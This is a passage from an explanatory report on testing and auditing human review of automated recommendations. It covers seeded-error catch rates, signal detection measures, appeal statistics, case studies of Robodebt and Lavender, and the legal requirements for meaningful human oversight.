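However, the scores overstated screeners' performance, because screeners found a smaller share of the real items (79%) than of the added images. One reason may be that some added images look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 added images. About a third showed a visible flaw or an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for items added to loose belongings in a tray and 8% for items added to a bag.

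A health insurer could make its test too easy by inventing a denial with an absurd diagnosis. Better test cases are wrong recommendations that the AI actually made and someone later caught, presented with the original paperwork. Even these may be too easy, since they exclude errors that nobody has found.

The difficulty of the planted errors can affect the score more than the reviewers do. Dong's team planted 26 errors of at least two points in an AI's five-point ratings of teaching videos, then showed the ratings to 12 experts. The experts objected to 29% of the two-point errors, 41% of the three-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors. A test with only four-point errors would have given almost twice the score of a test with only two-point errors. An organisation that wants to compare scores from two months needs to plant the same mix of errors in both.

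#### A worked example

Suppose an insurer places 60 seeded errors in Team A's queue and the reviewers correct 42. The catch rate is 42 ÷ 60, or 70%. The Wilson formula gives a 95% interval for a share *p* measured in *n* tests:

**(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96**

With *p* = 0.7 and *n* = 60, the interval runs from about 57% to 80%. This is precise enough to distinguish Team A from a team that catches 40% of errors, but not from one that catches 65%.

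The insurer can combine this result with an audit of real overrides to estimate how many real errors reviewers missed. Suppose the insurer rereads Team A's 376 overrides and finds that 280 corrected a real error. If reviewers catch 70% of errors, the AI must have made about 280 ÷ 0.7 = 400 errors, of which reviewers missed 120. Using the ends of the interval for the catch rate gives between 70 and about 210 missed errors.

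This estimate depends on the seeds being as hard to spot as real errors. If reviewers catch 70% of seeds but only 50% of real errors, the AI made 560 errors and 280 got through, more than twice the estimate. A blind second review of even a few hundred accepted cases is a useful check on this assumption.

### Telling poor detection from reluctance to override

A reviewer can miss errors by failing to see them or by setting too high a bar for acting on them. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, distinguishes these two causes. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who oversee AI.

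The theory assumes that each case produces some level of suspicion in the reviewer, and that wrong recommendations produce more on average. The reviewer overrides when suspicion passes a cut-off. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the average suspicion for wrong and for correct recommendations. Response bias, written c, shows how high the reviewer sets the cut-off. If H is the catch rate and F is the share of correct recommendations that reviewers override, then:

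**d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)**

**c = −½ × (Z(H) + Z(F))**

Z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so Z(50%) is 0, Z(70%) is 0.52 and Z(1%) is −2.33. A d′ of 0 means reviewers can't tell wrong recommendations from correct ones. A positive c means they lean towards accepting.

For Team A, d′ is 0.52 + 2.33, or 2.85, and c is 0.90. The last row of this table shows what would happen if Team A's reviewers kept their ability but became as reluctant to override as Team B's:

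| | Catch rate | Wrong override rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 70% | 1% | 2.85 | 0.90 |
| Team B | 40% | 0.6% | 2.26 | 1.38 |
| Team A with Team B's reluctance | 52% | 0.25% | 2.85 | 1.38 |

Reluctance to override the AI would alone cut Team A's catch rate by 18 percentage points, and Team B's weaker detection accounts for the other 12. Team B's manager should therefore look at what discourages overrides, such as extra paperwork, before paying for more training.

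Some reluctance is sensible when most recommendations are right. The best value of c depends on how common errors are and how much each mistake costs:

**Best c = ln(((1 − AI error rate) ÷ AI error rate) × (harm per wrong override ÷ harm per uncaught error)) ÷ d′**

With the earlier costs of $200 for a wrong override and $500 for an uncaught error, the best cut-off c is 0.79 for Team A, close to its actual 0.90. For Team B it is 0.68, about half its actual value. If Team B lowered its cut-off to 0.68 without getting better at detecting errors, it would catch 67% of them and wrongly override 3.5% of correct recommendations. Total harm per 10,000 cases would fall from about $251,000 to $195,000.

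Dong's 12 experts objected to 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings, which gives a d′ of only 1.13. In a queue of 1,000 cases with a 4% error rate, reviewers like these would raise 96 mistaken objections while catching about 18 errors. The catch rate alone would not have revealed this. (The experts only had to say that they disagreed with the AI, which is easier than overriding it at work.)

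Measuring accuracy alone can also miss a change in the cut-off. Benk and Miller's participants looked for themes rather than AI errors. Those who received recommendations needed less evidence to decide that a theme was present, but their accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly from those of participants who received none. People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity but shifted their cut-off just as much.

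Low sensitivity isn't always the reviewer's fault. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes between whether the signs of a problem are available and whether the person can detect them. If several good reviewers miss the same seeded error, the file may lack the evidence they needed.

The formulas assume that suspicion varies equally for right and wrong recommendations, and they can't be used if reviewers catch every seeded error, because Z(100%) is infinite. They also require a reliable figure for wrong overrides, which seeded errors alone can't provide. Buser and colleagues could not calculate sensitivity at their airport because the screening system did not separate false alarms from bags that screeners had rejected for other reasons, such as too much liquid.

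### Comparing busy and quiet hours

Seeded errors can also show whether workload is harming the review. The manager defines a busy hour, for example one when more than 12 cases arrive per reviewer, and then assigns each seeded error at random to a busy or a quiet hour. Each reviewer should receive seeded errors in both. Otherwise, a difference between hours might only reflect that junior staff work the busy shift.

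The number of seeds needed depends on how small a drop the manager wants to detect. These figures assume a 70% catch rate in quiet hours and an 80% chance of detecting the drop if it is real:

| Catch rate in busy hours | Seeds needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90 |
| 55% | 160 |
| 60% | 350 |
| 65% | 1,370 |

Suppose reviewers catch 112 of 160 seeds in quiet hours (70%) and 88 of 160 in busy hours (55%). The difference is 15 percentage points with a margin of error of about 10, so review does get worse in busy hours, but the drop could be anywhere from 5 to 25 points. At 12 seeds a day, about 1% of a queue of 1,200 cases, collecting 320 results takes 27 working days. If each seed takes 15.5 minutes to review, as wrong recommendations did in the timing example, the test uses about three hours of the team's time a day.

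Most organisations cannot seed enough errors to detect small effects. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre on airport security, cites a study in which screeners with a high workload detected 2% fewer added images after ten minutes, and the decline sped up as the shift went on. An insurer would need about 8,400 seeded errors in each group to detect a fall in the detection rate from 70% to 68%.

Seeds also change the share of errors that reviewers catch, which is what they are meant to measure, because people find a larger share of errors when errors are more common. Adding 12 seeds a day to a queue with 60 real errors makes little difference, but adding 12 to a queue with only 6 real errors triples the total. A manager with a very accurate AI should use fewer seeds a day and wait longer for the results.

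### Keeping seeded errors from doing harm

A seeded error must never take effect. The safest seed is a copy of a closed case with the personal details changed and the organisation's own contact details, so that any letter sent by mistake reaches only the organisation. The software marks the case in a field that reviewers can't see and blocks any letter, payment or change to a record. Someone should test that block with a few dummy cases before seeding starts, then check daily that the number of seeds removed matches the number added. Seeds should stay out of the AI's training data and the organisation's statistics.

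If the organisation instead changes the recommendation on a real, open case, a person must decide that case again without the seed. Airports follow this rule by having screeners examine the real bag after they spot an added image. Buser and colleagues warn that, as a side effect, screeners may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that its image contains no test item. An insurer should handle every override the same way until someone has resolved it, whether or not the case was a seed.

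Planting errors in live work is sometimes too dangerous, for example when a nurse acts on a recommendation within seconds. A simulation like *Opioid Room of Horrors* lets staff make mistakes without putting a patient at risk. Only 55% of its participants noticed a documented allergy. But staff in a simulation know they are being tested, so their results are weaker evidence of how they perform on an ordinary busy day.

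Reviewers also deserve protection from being judged on too few tests. Under European rules, airport screeners who score below a set level must take extra training, and some airports reward or penalise staff for their scores. Buser's team calculated how many tests it takes to make scores reliable enough for such uses. Reliability is the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences in performance. Reaching 0.7, which is enough for a first impression, took about 100 tests per screener. For decisions with consequences for an individual, the team recommends at least 0.8, which took 214 tests on average.

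If an insurer's reviewers resembled those screeners, 24 reviewers sharing 12 seeds a day would each need almost two years to produce 214 results, though results for the whole team would arrive far sooner. The insurer should tell reviewers that it uses seeds, publish only the team's results and promise not to discipline anyone for missing a seed, so that nobody has a reason to look for seeds instead of real errors.

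### What appeals can prove

Appeals come from real cases and cost the organisation nothing extra to collect, but they reveal only mistakes that somebody contests, which excludes wrongful approvals.

*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities that 19 private Medicare insurers handled in June 2024. These insurers cover about 86% of people with private Medicare plans, according to PALTmed's *OIG report finds Medicare Advantage plans overturned 95 appealed SNF admission denials* (2026). The insurers denied 12% of the requests. Patients and their doctors or hospitals appealed 18% of the denials, and 95% of those appeals succeeded.

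For every 10,000 requests, those rates give:

| Outcome | Number | Share of denials |
|---|---|---|
| Denied | 1,200 | 100% |
| Appealed and reversed | 205 | 17% |
| Appealed and upheld | 11 | 1% |
| Never appealed | 984 | 82% |

The insurers therefore reversed about 17% of all their denials. Nobody knows how many of the 984 unappealed denials were wrong, so the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 17% to 99%. The 95% success rate of appeals can't be used to estimate errors among the unappealed denials, because people probably appeal when they have a strong case and someone to help them.

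A high success rate on appeal also doesn't mean that a larger share of denials was reversed. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), by a health policy research organisation, gives figures for two other types of care:

| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Share of all denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
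| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |

The success rates range from 36% to 95%, but the shares in the last column, which are calculated from the two columns before it, vary much less.

Even a reversal doesn't prove that the reviewer made a mistake. Connole reports that AHIP, the insurers' trade association, criticised the inspector general for leaving out the reasons for denials. According to AHIP, insurers often reverse a denial because the doctor's office has sent information that was missing from the original request. In such cases, the reviewer may have decided correctly based on the original request. KFF suggests that insurers may also reverse a denial to keep the case from reaching an independent reviewer, since losing there would hurt the plan's quality rating.

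HHS OIG concluded from the high success rate that insurers initially denied some patients medically necessary care. That is reasonable, since it would be false only if missing paperwork explained nearly every reversal. But if new paperwork explained half of the reversals, only about 100 of the 1,200 denials, or 9%, would be known errors that a careful reviewer could have caught. Any organisation can find its own figure by recording whether each successful appeal included new evidence.

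naviHealth, the company whose length-of-stay target put pressure on its coordinators, handled half of all the requests. It denied 14% of them, compared with 11% when insurers handled requests themselves and 9% at other contractors. Insurers reversed 97% of its denials that patients appealed. If people appealed naviHealth's denials at the overall rate of 18%, insurers reversed about 17% of them, almost the same share as for the whole group. naviHealth may also have received different kinds of patients.

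These figures don't separate requests that software had scored from those it hadn't, or quick reviews from slow ones, so they can't show that an algorithm or a rushed reviewer caused the denials.

An insurer could learn much more by having clinicians reread a random sample of unappealed denials, using only the evidence available at the time. Suppose 60 of 300 were wrong, or 20%, with a confidence interval of 16% to 25%. At that rate, the 984 unappealed denials would include about 197 errors. If all 205 reversals were also errors, a third of all denials would have been wrong. The clinicians should prioritize groups with unusual results, such as nursing home residents, whose requests the insurers denied 40% of the time, compared with 11% for everyone else.

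## Tracing a harm back to staffing, time limits and targets

Figures for a whole queue can show that reviewers are missing errors, but not why. When a particular decision has harmed someone, an investigator has to work back from it and test four explanations: the recommendation was wrong, the reviewer lacked time, the reviewer had a reason not to disagree with it, or the reviewer lacked information or skill. Several can be true at once.

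### Records and comparisons

Suppose a reviewer at an insurer accepts a software recommendation to stop paying for a patient's rehabilitation, and the patient falls at home two days later. The fall doesn't prove that the decision was wrong. The investigator needs the file exactly as it stood when the reviewer accepted the recommendation, because anything learned later makes the right answer look more obvious than it was.

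| Explanation | Records that would show it | Comparison that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| The recommendation was wrong | The software's output, version and inputs, the file as it stood, appeal files | Other experts decide the case without seeing the recommendation |
| The reviewer lacked time | Opening and closing times, rosters, queue length, the timing study | The same reviewer's catch rate on busy and quiet days |
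| The reviewer had reason not to disagree | Targets, scorecards, supervisors' messages, override forms, disciplinary files | Catch rates before and after a target changed |
| The reviewer lacked information or skill | Documents opened, access rights, training records | Experienced reviewers try the same file, with and without the missing evidence |

A single record rarely shows why a review was rushed. A reviewer who spent 40 seconds on a file that normally takes 23 minutes can't have read it, but the cause could have been a long queue, a target or carelessness. Lack of time is a poor explanation if the queue was short that hour and colleagues were spending 20 minutes on similar files.

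Records made before the harm deserve more weight than interviews held after it, because by then the reviewer has a reason to blame the workload and the manager has a reason to blame the reviewer. The organisation should copy its logs and messages as soon as it learns of the harm.

#### How much workload explains

A comparison of busy and quiet hours gives an estimate of how many missed errors the workload caused:

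**Share due to workload = (catch rate in quiet hours − catch rate in busy hours) ÷ (1 − catch rate in busy hours)**

In the earlier test with seeded errors, reviewers caught 70% in quiet hours and 55% in busy ones. Out of 100 errors in busy hours, they miss 45. They would have missed 30 of those in quiet hours too, so workload accounts for the other 15, or a third of the misses. Given the test's margin of error, that share could be anywhere from about a ninth to more than half.

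For the patient who fell, this means roughly a one-in-three chance that a quieter hour would have prevented the mistake, assuming that busy hours never help a reviewer catch an error. That is enough to justify hiring, but it can't establish what happened in one case. The 40-second log entry is better evidence about this patient than the average is.

#### When several things changed at once

Measuring the effect of a change in targets requires a comparison group. If a team's catch rate falls from 68% to 50% after its manager introduces an agreement target, while a similar team without the target falls from 66% to 61%, the target probably accounts for 13 points of the first team's 18-point drop. But if the manager also cut the first team's staff that month, the comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes.

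An experiment can. The investigator takes 200 errors that reviewers missed, divides them at random into four groups and gives them to comparable reviewers who haven't seen them before. The results might look like this:

| Conditions for the second attempt | Errors caught |
|---|---|
| Same time limit and same rules | 10 of 50 |
| Twice the time | 25 of 50 |
| Same time, but supervisors never see the overrides | 14 of 50 |
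| Same time, with extra records attached | 12 of 50 |

The first row is necessary because a new reviewer will catch some errors under any conditions. Here extra time raises the catch rate by 30 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 18 points. The smaller gains in the last two rows could be due to chance.

If no single change helps, the investigator should try the changes together. Extra time may make no difference if reviewers fear a penalty for disagreeing, and they can't use the freedom to disagree if they don't have time.

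### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019 and claimed back welfare payments, is unusually well documented. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It obtained more than 958,000 government documents and heard 115 witnesses, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), which reprints the inquiry's overview.

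Robodebt was simple automation with an unlawful rule. More review time alone would not have cured it.

#### How averaging produced debts

A welfare recipient's benefit for each fortnight depended on earnings in that fortnight. The Department of Human Services compared the earnings people had declared with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. If the two differed and the recipient didn't explain why, software spread the employer's figure evenly over the period the employer reported, which was often a whole year. For any fortnight in which the averaged amount was more than the person could earn without losing benefit, the software recorded an overpayment.

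Someone might spend half a year unemployed and on benefit, then earn $2,000 a fortnight for the other half. Their annual income would be $26,000, which averages $1,000 a fortnight. Under a simplified version of the real rules, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight. The person would owe nothing, because they earned nothing while on benefit. The software would use the average instead and calculate that each of the 13 benefit payments was $450 too high, for a debt of $5,850. With the scheme's 10% penalty, the bill would be $6,435.

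Averaging gives the right answer for someone with a steady income, but many people on benefits don't have one. The department had evidence of the problem before launch. A summary of the inquiry's findings released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet describes a 2014 analysis in which just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amount staff calculated by hand. The analysis made the right comparison by applying both methods to the same debts, though the 95% figure doesn't show how large the differences were.

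The department later reported that about 80% of the letters it sent between July and December 2016 had ended in a debt, and critics took this to mean a 20% error rate. This figure was much less useful than the earlier one. It can't be used to work out the error rate, because averaging had produced many of the debts the department counted as confirmed.

#### The checks that disappeared

| | Earlier reviews | Robodebt |
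|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | About 20,000 a year | About 783,000 planned for 2016–17 |
| Who looked for an explanation | A compliance officer, who read the file and contacted the recipient | The recipient, online |
| If the recipient had no payslips | The officer required details from the employer | Software averaged the income |

The department planned to handle 39 times as many cases as before. Carney (2018), a law professor who had decided welfare appeals, quotes the planned number from a report by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. In September 2016 the department began sending 20,000 notices a week, equal to the number of cases officers had previously reviewed in a year.

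The government expected the wider package to save $1.7 billion over five years, most of it from this scheme. Those savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. The time an old-style review took isn't public, but if it was two hours, 20,000 reviews a year would need about 36 officers under the earlier staffing formula, and 783,000 would need about 1,400.

The department therefore relied on recipients to catch its errors. It left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would respond online. It also demanded proof of earnings from up to five years earlier, although its website had told people to keep payslips for six months. In a 2015 pilot with 2,600 people, about 60% never responded, so recipients could be expected to correct at most about 40% of wrong debts. By 27 January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone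 through the online system.

#### Testing the four explanations

The recommendation was wrong. Averaging contradicted a law that tied benefits to actual fortnightly income, as the government's own lawyers had warned in 2014.

Lack of time is harder to separate from the rule as a cause of the harm, but two periods when officers were involved allow a comparison. In 2015 officers ran a manual version of the scheme, which also used averaging when people didn't respond. In 2017 the minister restored a manual step before any debt based on averaged income, but the government kept raising such debts until November 2019. The rule was unlawful both times, and an officer who followed it would have reached the same wrong figure even with a whole day for each case.

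Officers needed both time and permission to look for better evidence. A whistle-blower quoted in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* said staff were "not allowed to check the results of the automated system" against evidence the department already held. The department called the whistle-blower's claims incorrect, but the inquiry treated a later manual check as an admission that some staff concerns were valid.

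Staff also had reasons not to object. The inquiry found that decision-makers measured success by the number of completed reviews and the amount saved. Karen Harfield, a general manager at the department, testified that senior staff resisted an overhaul because budget targets required more cases (The New Daily, 2022). In YourLifeChoices' *Robo-debt whistleblowers lift the lid on the controversial scheme*, a contractor describes a target of three finished reviews a day and 15 a week, but a department spokesman denies that staff had to finish a set number each week. Rosters and the team's daily tallies could settle whether individual officers had quotas, but not how many of the finished reviews were wrong.

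Staff skill became a problem later, when the online system worked so badly that the department had to hire people to answer calls and handle reviews. The government didn't want more permanent public servants, so from 2018 the department used labour-hire companies as well as short-term contracts. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, the short-term employees lacked the necessary expertise. This may have made the service worse, but it can't explain the wrong debts of 2016.

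#### The harm, and why earlier investigations missed the cause

The government eventually refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts worth $1.751 billion. Some people with alleged debts died by suicide. By July 2017 the minister knew of at least two such deaths in which relatives had named the scheme as a factor.

The department investigated one of these deaths by asking whether staff had followed procedure, which the inquiry called superficial. An investigation like that misses faults in the procedure itself. Similarly, when tribunal members ruled in a person's appeal that averaging couldn't prove a debt, the department corrected that case but kept using averaging for everyone else. A manager who reads appeal files together can see when many decisions were overturned for the same reason.

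The first robodebt class-action settlement paid recipients about $112 million in 2022. The Federal Court approved a further $475 million on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports about 125,000 registered claimants, so the $475 million averages $3,800 each. It puts the government's total cost at more than $2.4 billion. Payments should start by the end of 2026, according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*.

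### Lavender and the 20-second claim

There is much less evidence about review time for Lavender, a system that the Israeli army reportedly used in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call, described a targeting process with little human oversight. According to a repost of *'Lavender'*, the army relied almost completely on the system in the first weeks of the war, when it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians.

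In a passage quoted by Longreads (2024), one source said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp". The source reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. Officers reportedly did not have to examine the intelligence behind the system's choice.

If the account is accurate, this officer did not read the evidence for each target. One person could get through 37,000 names in about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, but would need nearly 6,200 hours at ten minutes each.

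What the officer checked is more informative than how many seconds the check took. Confirming that a target is male catches an error only when the system has marked a woman. An opinion column on the investigation in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) gives Lavender's reported error rate as 10% and mentions people who shared a militant's name or had inherited a phone number. An officer who spent five minutes confirming the sex of a man misidentified by his name would still approve the strike.

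The claim is one person's estimate of their own habits, unlike the 1.2-second figure for Cigna's doctors, which was an average from company records. It doesn't show what other officers did, how many people the army killed by mistake, whether a longer review would have saved them, or whether someone else checked the targets at another stage.

According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the Israeli army says that the data is only advisory and that people make the key targeting decisions. That could be formally true even if the account of 20-second approvals is accurate, since an officer who approves a target after 20 seconds has still made the decision. The two sides disagree about whether the decision involved any real judgement.

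The investigation rests on six unnamed intelligence sources. The Guardian's report used the same sources, according to The Conversation, so it isn't independent confirmation. The typical review time, the 10% error rate and the number of mistaken strikes remain unverified. To check them, an investigator would need the approval logs, the orders that set the required checks, the sample used to calculate the error rate and the army's assessments after each strike.

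If officers had no reasonable chance to verify the targets, Jovchevski and colleagues would attribute the resulting deaths to wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system, not to automation bias. On that view, an investigator should look first at whoever approved the procedure.

### Does the nearest person take the blame?

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people often blame an automated system's failure on someone who had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and managed it.

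Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level, so operators inferred it from a different tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

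Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that without "human failures" the accident would have been minor. But managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe that clogged that night, and they had told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money. Designers had left the operators without the reading they needed, and regulators had overlooked poor maintenance. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse but objects to treating their actions as the whole explanation.

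#### The duty to refuse

One reply is that professionals can't pass their duties on to an employer. A doctor who signs a denial is telling the patient that a doctor has judged the case. Doctors who haven't read the file can decline to sign, however long the queue. Jovchevski and colleagues partly support this reply, since they regard following a system without looking at readily available evidence as a form of negligence when the stakes are high.

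The reply is strongest when the reviewer knows the check is a sham and can bear the consequences of refusing. It is weaker for a clerk who doesn't know the system's error rate, or who would be replaced the next day by someone more compliant. Refusing may also fail to prevent the harm. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised concerns about Robodebt with supervisors in early 2016 and with the head of the department in January 2017. She had done what a conscientious employee could do, and people with more power had been warned, but the scheme continued for almost three more years.

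The duty also applies further up. In 2017 a government lawyer wrote an opinion supporting averaging. The inquiry found that the opinion was wrong and that pressure from a colleague had influenced it. Departments used the opinion to defend the scheme, so the lawyer's refusal to write it could have had far more effect than an officer's refusal.

Robodebt only partly fits Elish's pattern. SBS reported that a later inquiry into public servants' conduct found that some senior officials had given junior staff unsustainable workloads and then deflected accountability. But the official findings were mostly about senior people. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. It found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading officials preparing a Cabinet submission and the other by misleading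 the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four of corrupt conduct. It did not refer the two for prosecution, because there wasn't enough admissible evidence.

The Robodebt investigators may have blamed people higher up because they had internal emails and drafts as well as the final decisions. There were also few reviewers to blame, since the scheme had removed most of them. When an insurer puts a doctor's name on every denial, it is easier to blame the doctor.

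#### Dividing responsibility

| | Evidence of greater responsibility | Evidence of less |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Had the time, evidence and authority, and colleagues caught the same error | Colleagues missed it too, or the reviewer had reported the problem |
| Manager | Set a limit below the timed minimum, penalised sound overrides or ignored warnings | Measured the catch rate and acted when it fell |
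| Supplier | Overstated accuracy, hid a known fault or designed a screen that left out key evidence | Disclosed the error rate and the checks that the system needed |

The fairest way to judge the reviewer is to give the same file to 20 comparable colleagues under the same conditions. If 18 catch the error, the reviewer needs to explain why they missed it. If only two do, almost anyone in the reviewer's position would probably have made the same mistake. The manager's responsibility depends heavily on what they knew, so dated warnings and test results matter more than the written policy. To assess the supplier's responsibility, an investigator should compare the error rate stated in the contract with the actual rate on the customer's cases, and check whether a software update came shortly before the harm.

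The shares of responsibility needn't add up to 100%. Suppose a supplier promises an AI that is wrong 2% of the time, but it is wrong 10% of the time. Meanwhile, a manager halves the review time and the catch rate falls from 60% to 30%. For every 1,000 cases, reviewers would miss this many errors:

| | Proper review time | Half the time |
|---|---|---|
| AI as promised | 8 | 14 |
| AI as delivered | 40 | 70 |

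Together, the two failures add 62 missed errors. An accurate AI would have prevented 56 of the 70 missed errors, and proper review time would have prevented 30. These sum to 86, more than 62, because either remedy alone would have prevented some of the same errors. The supplier and the manager can each truthfully say that the other could have prevented many of the errors, but this doesn't reduce the number each could have prevented.

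## What the law requires of human review

A growing number of laws set out, before any harm occurs, what a human review must involve. Some require only that a person take part in the decision. Others require that person to have authority and training, or to look at particular evidence. New rules in Colorado require the organisation to prove that the review was real. Very few of these laws mention how long a reviewer has or how many cases are waiting.

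### A person must take part

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people still have the right to have a human step in, to give their side and to contest the result.

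The word "solely" in Article 22 means that an organisation can put a clerk at the end of the process and argue that the decision is no longer fully automated. The article doesn't specify what the clerk has to do, and it doesn't mention time or workload. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) quotes the researcher Ben Wagner, who in 2019 called this arrangement "quasi-automation", meaning that people act as a rubber stamp in an otherwise automatic process.

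In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In the case, a lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, a low enough score led to a refusal almost every time.

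Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, read the judgment as covering the whole process of granting a loan. On their reading, a decision can count as automated even if the person who signs it has real power to decide otherwise, so what clerks do with bad scores matters more than their formal authority. The judgment concerned a score that one company passed to another, and it is less clear how it applies to an organisation that produces its own scores.

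The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 similarly treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The Act doesn't mention review time, but ministers can make regulations that further define meaningful involvement. The Act is more permissive than the GDPR because it generally allows fully automated decisions as long as people can get an explanation, respond, reach a human and contest the result. Its strict limits apply mainly to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records.

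### The person must have authority and competence

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include software that selects job applicants. Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. This includes being able to understand the system's limits, override its output, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias.

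Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article mentions review time or workload. "Support" could be read to include enough time, since even a trained reviewer with full authority can't check a file without it, but a regulator would have to argue successfully for that reading.

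Under the Act as first adopted, these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the start until as late as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Deployers should check the current consolidated text before relying on these dates.

#### Uneven duties for providers and deployers

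Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act is wrong to place the duty to address automation bias on the provider, or at least on the provider alone. Research links the bias to tiredness, training, workload and accountability, as well as to the design of the screen. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer controls almost everything else, and it is the deployer's staff who exhibit the bias. Article 26, which sets out deployers' duties, doesn't mention it.

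A provider might therefore try to comply by putting a paragraph in the manual while its customer gives reviewers 20 seconds per case. That paragraph might help a little, as the short briefing did in Skitka's flight experiment.

Laux and Ruschemeier think that the two articles should be read together, so that deployers must also deal with the causes of automation bias that they control. They also argue that a warning that changes nothing can't be enough, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. Both interpretations are plausible, but neither is settled law.

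They also point out the opposite risk, that a provider worried about Article 14 could design its system to encourage overrides, for example by displaying warnings that its output may be wrong. The provider would look compliant, but mistaken overrides would harm the deployer and the people it makes decisions about.

#### Proving that bias occurred

A breach of these duties can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, but someone has to prove the breach. One bad decision can't show that a reviewer was biased, because careful reviewers also make mistakes. Laux and Ruschemeier expect that re-enacting a review as an experiment would usually cost too much, so courts would rely on experts who examine the conditions of the review, including the time stamps on decisions. The cost may be lower than they expect if the deployer already places seeded errors in its queue, because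 it would have experimental results before any dispute began.

The right decision can also be unclear. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring tool whose provider promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and the tool selects four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which breaches the provider's limit, although selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. A reviewer might reasonably decide that the selection was fair. EU discrimination law relies more on context than on a fixed percentage, so accepting the tool's list would not prove automation bias.

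Certain tools that pose no significant risk are exempt from these duties under Article 6(3). One example is a tool that isn't meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment without proper human review. The provider decides whether its own tool qualifies. Laux and Ruschemeier object that a tool meant only to support a decision can still sway the person making it. The exemption never covers tools that profile people, so software that scores job applicants would remain high-risk.

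A bank could meet the AI Act's requirements, with a well-designed system and trained staff who have full authority, and its refusals could still count as automated under the GDPR if those staff drew strongly on the score.

#### California's privacy regulations

From 1 January 2027, California's privacy regulations will apply a three-part test to human review, which Zweifel-Keegan (2026) sets out in *A view from DC*. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision, but no part of the test includes a requirement about time.

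This test determines whether the regulations on automated decisions apply. If a business makes a decision with human involvement that passes the test, the regulations don't cover its software. They then don't require the business to tell people about the system or offer a way to opt out or appeal. The business therefore has a much stronger reason to document a review that passes than to find out whether the review catches errors.

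### The person must look at particular evidence

Requiring reviewers to read specific evidence protects review time more than requiring them to have training or authority, because reading takes time even if the law sets no minimum.

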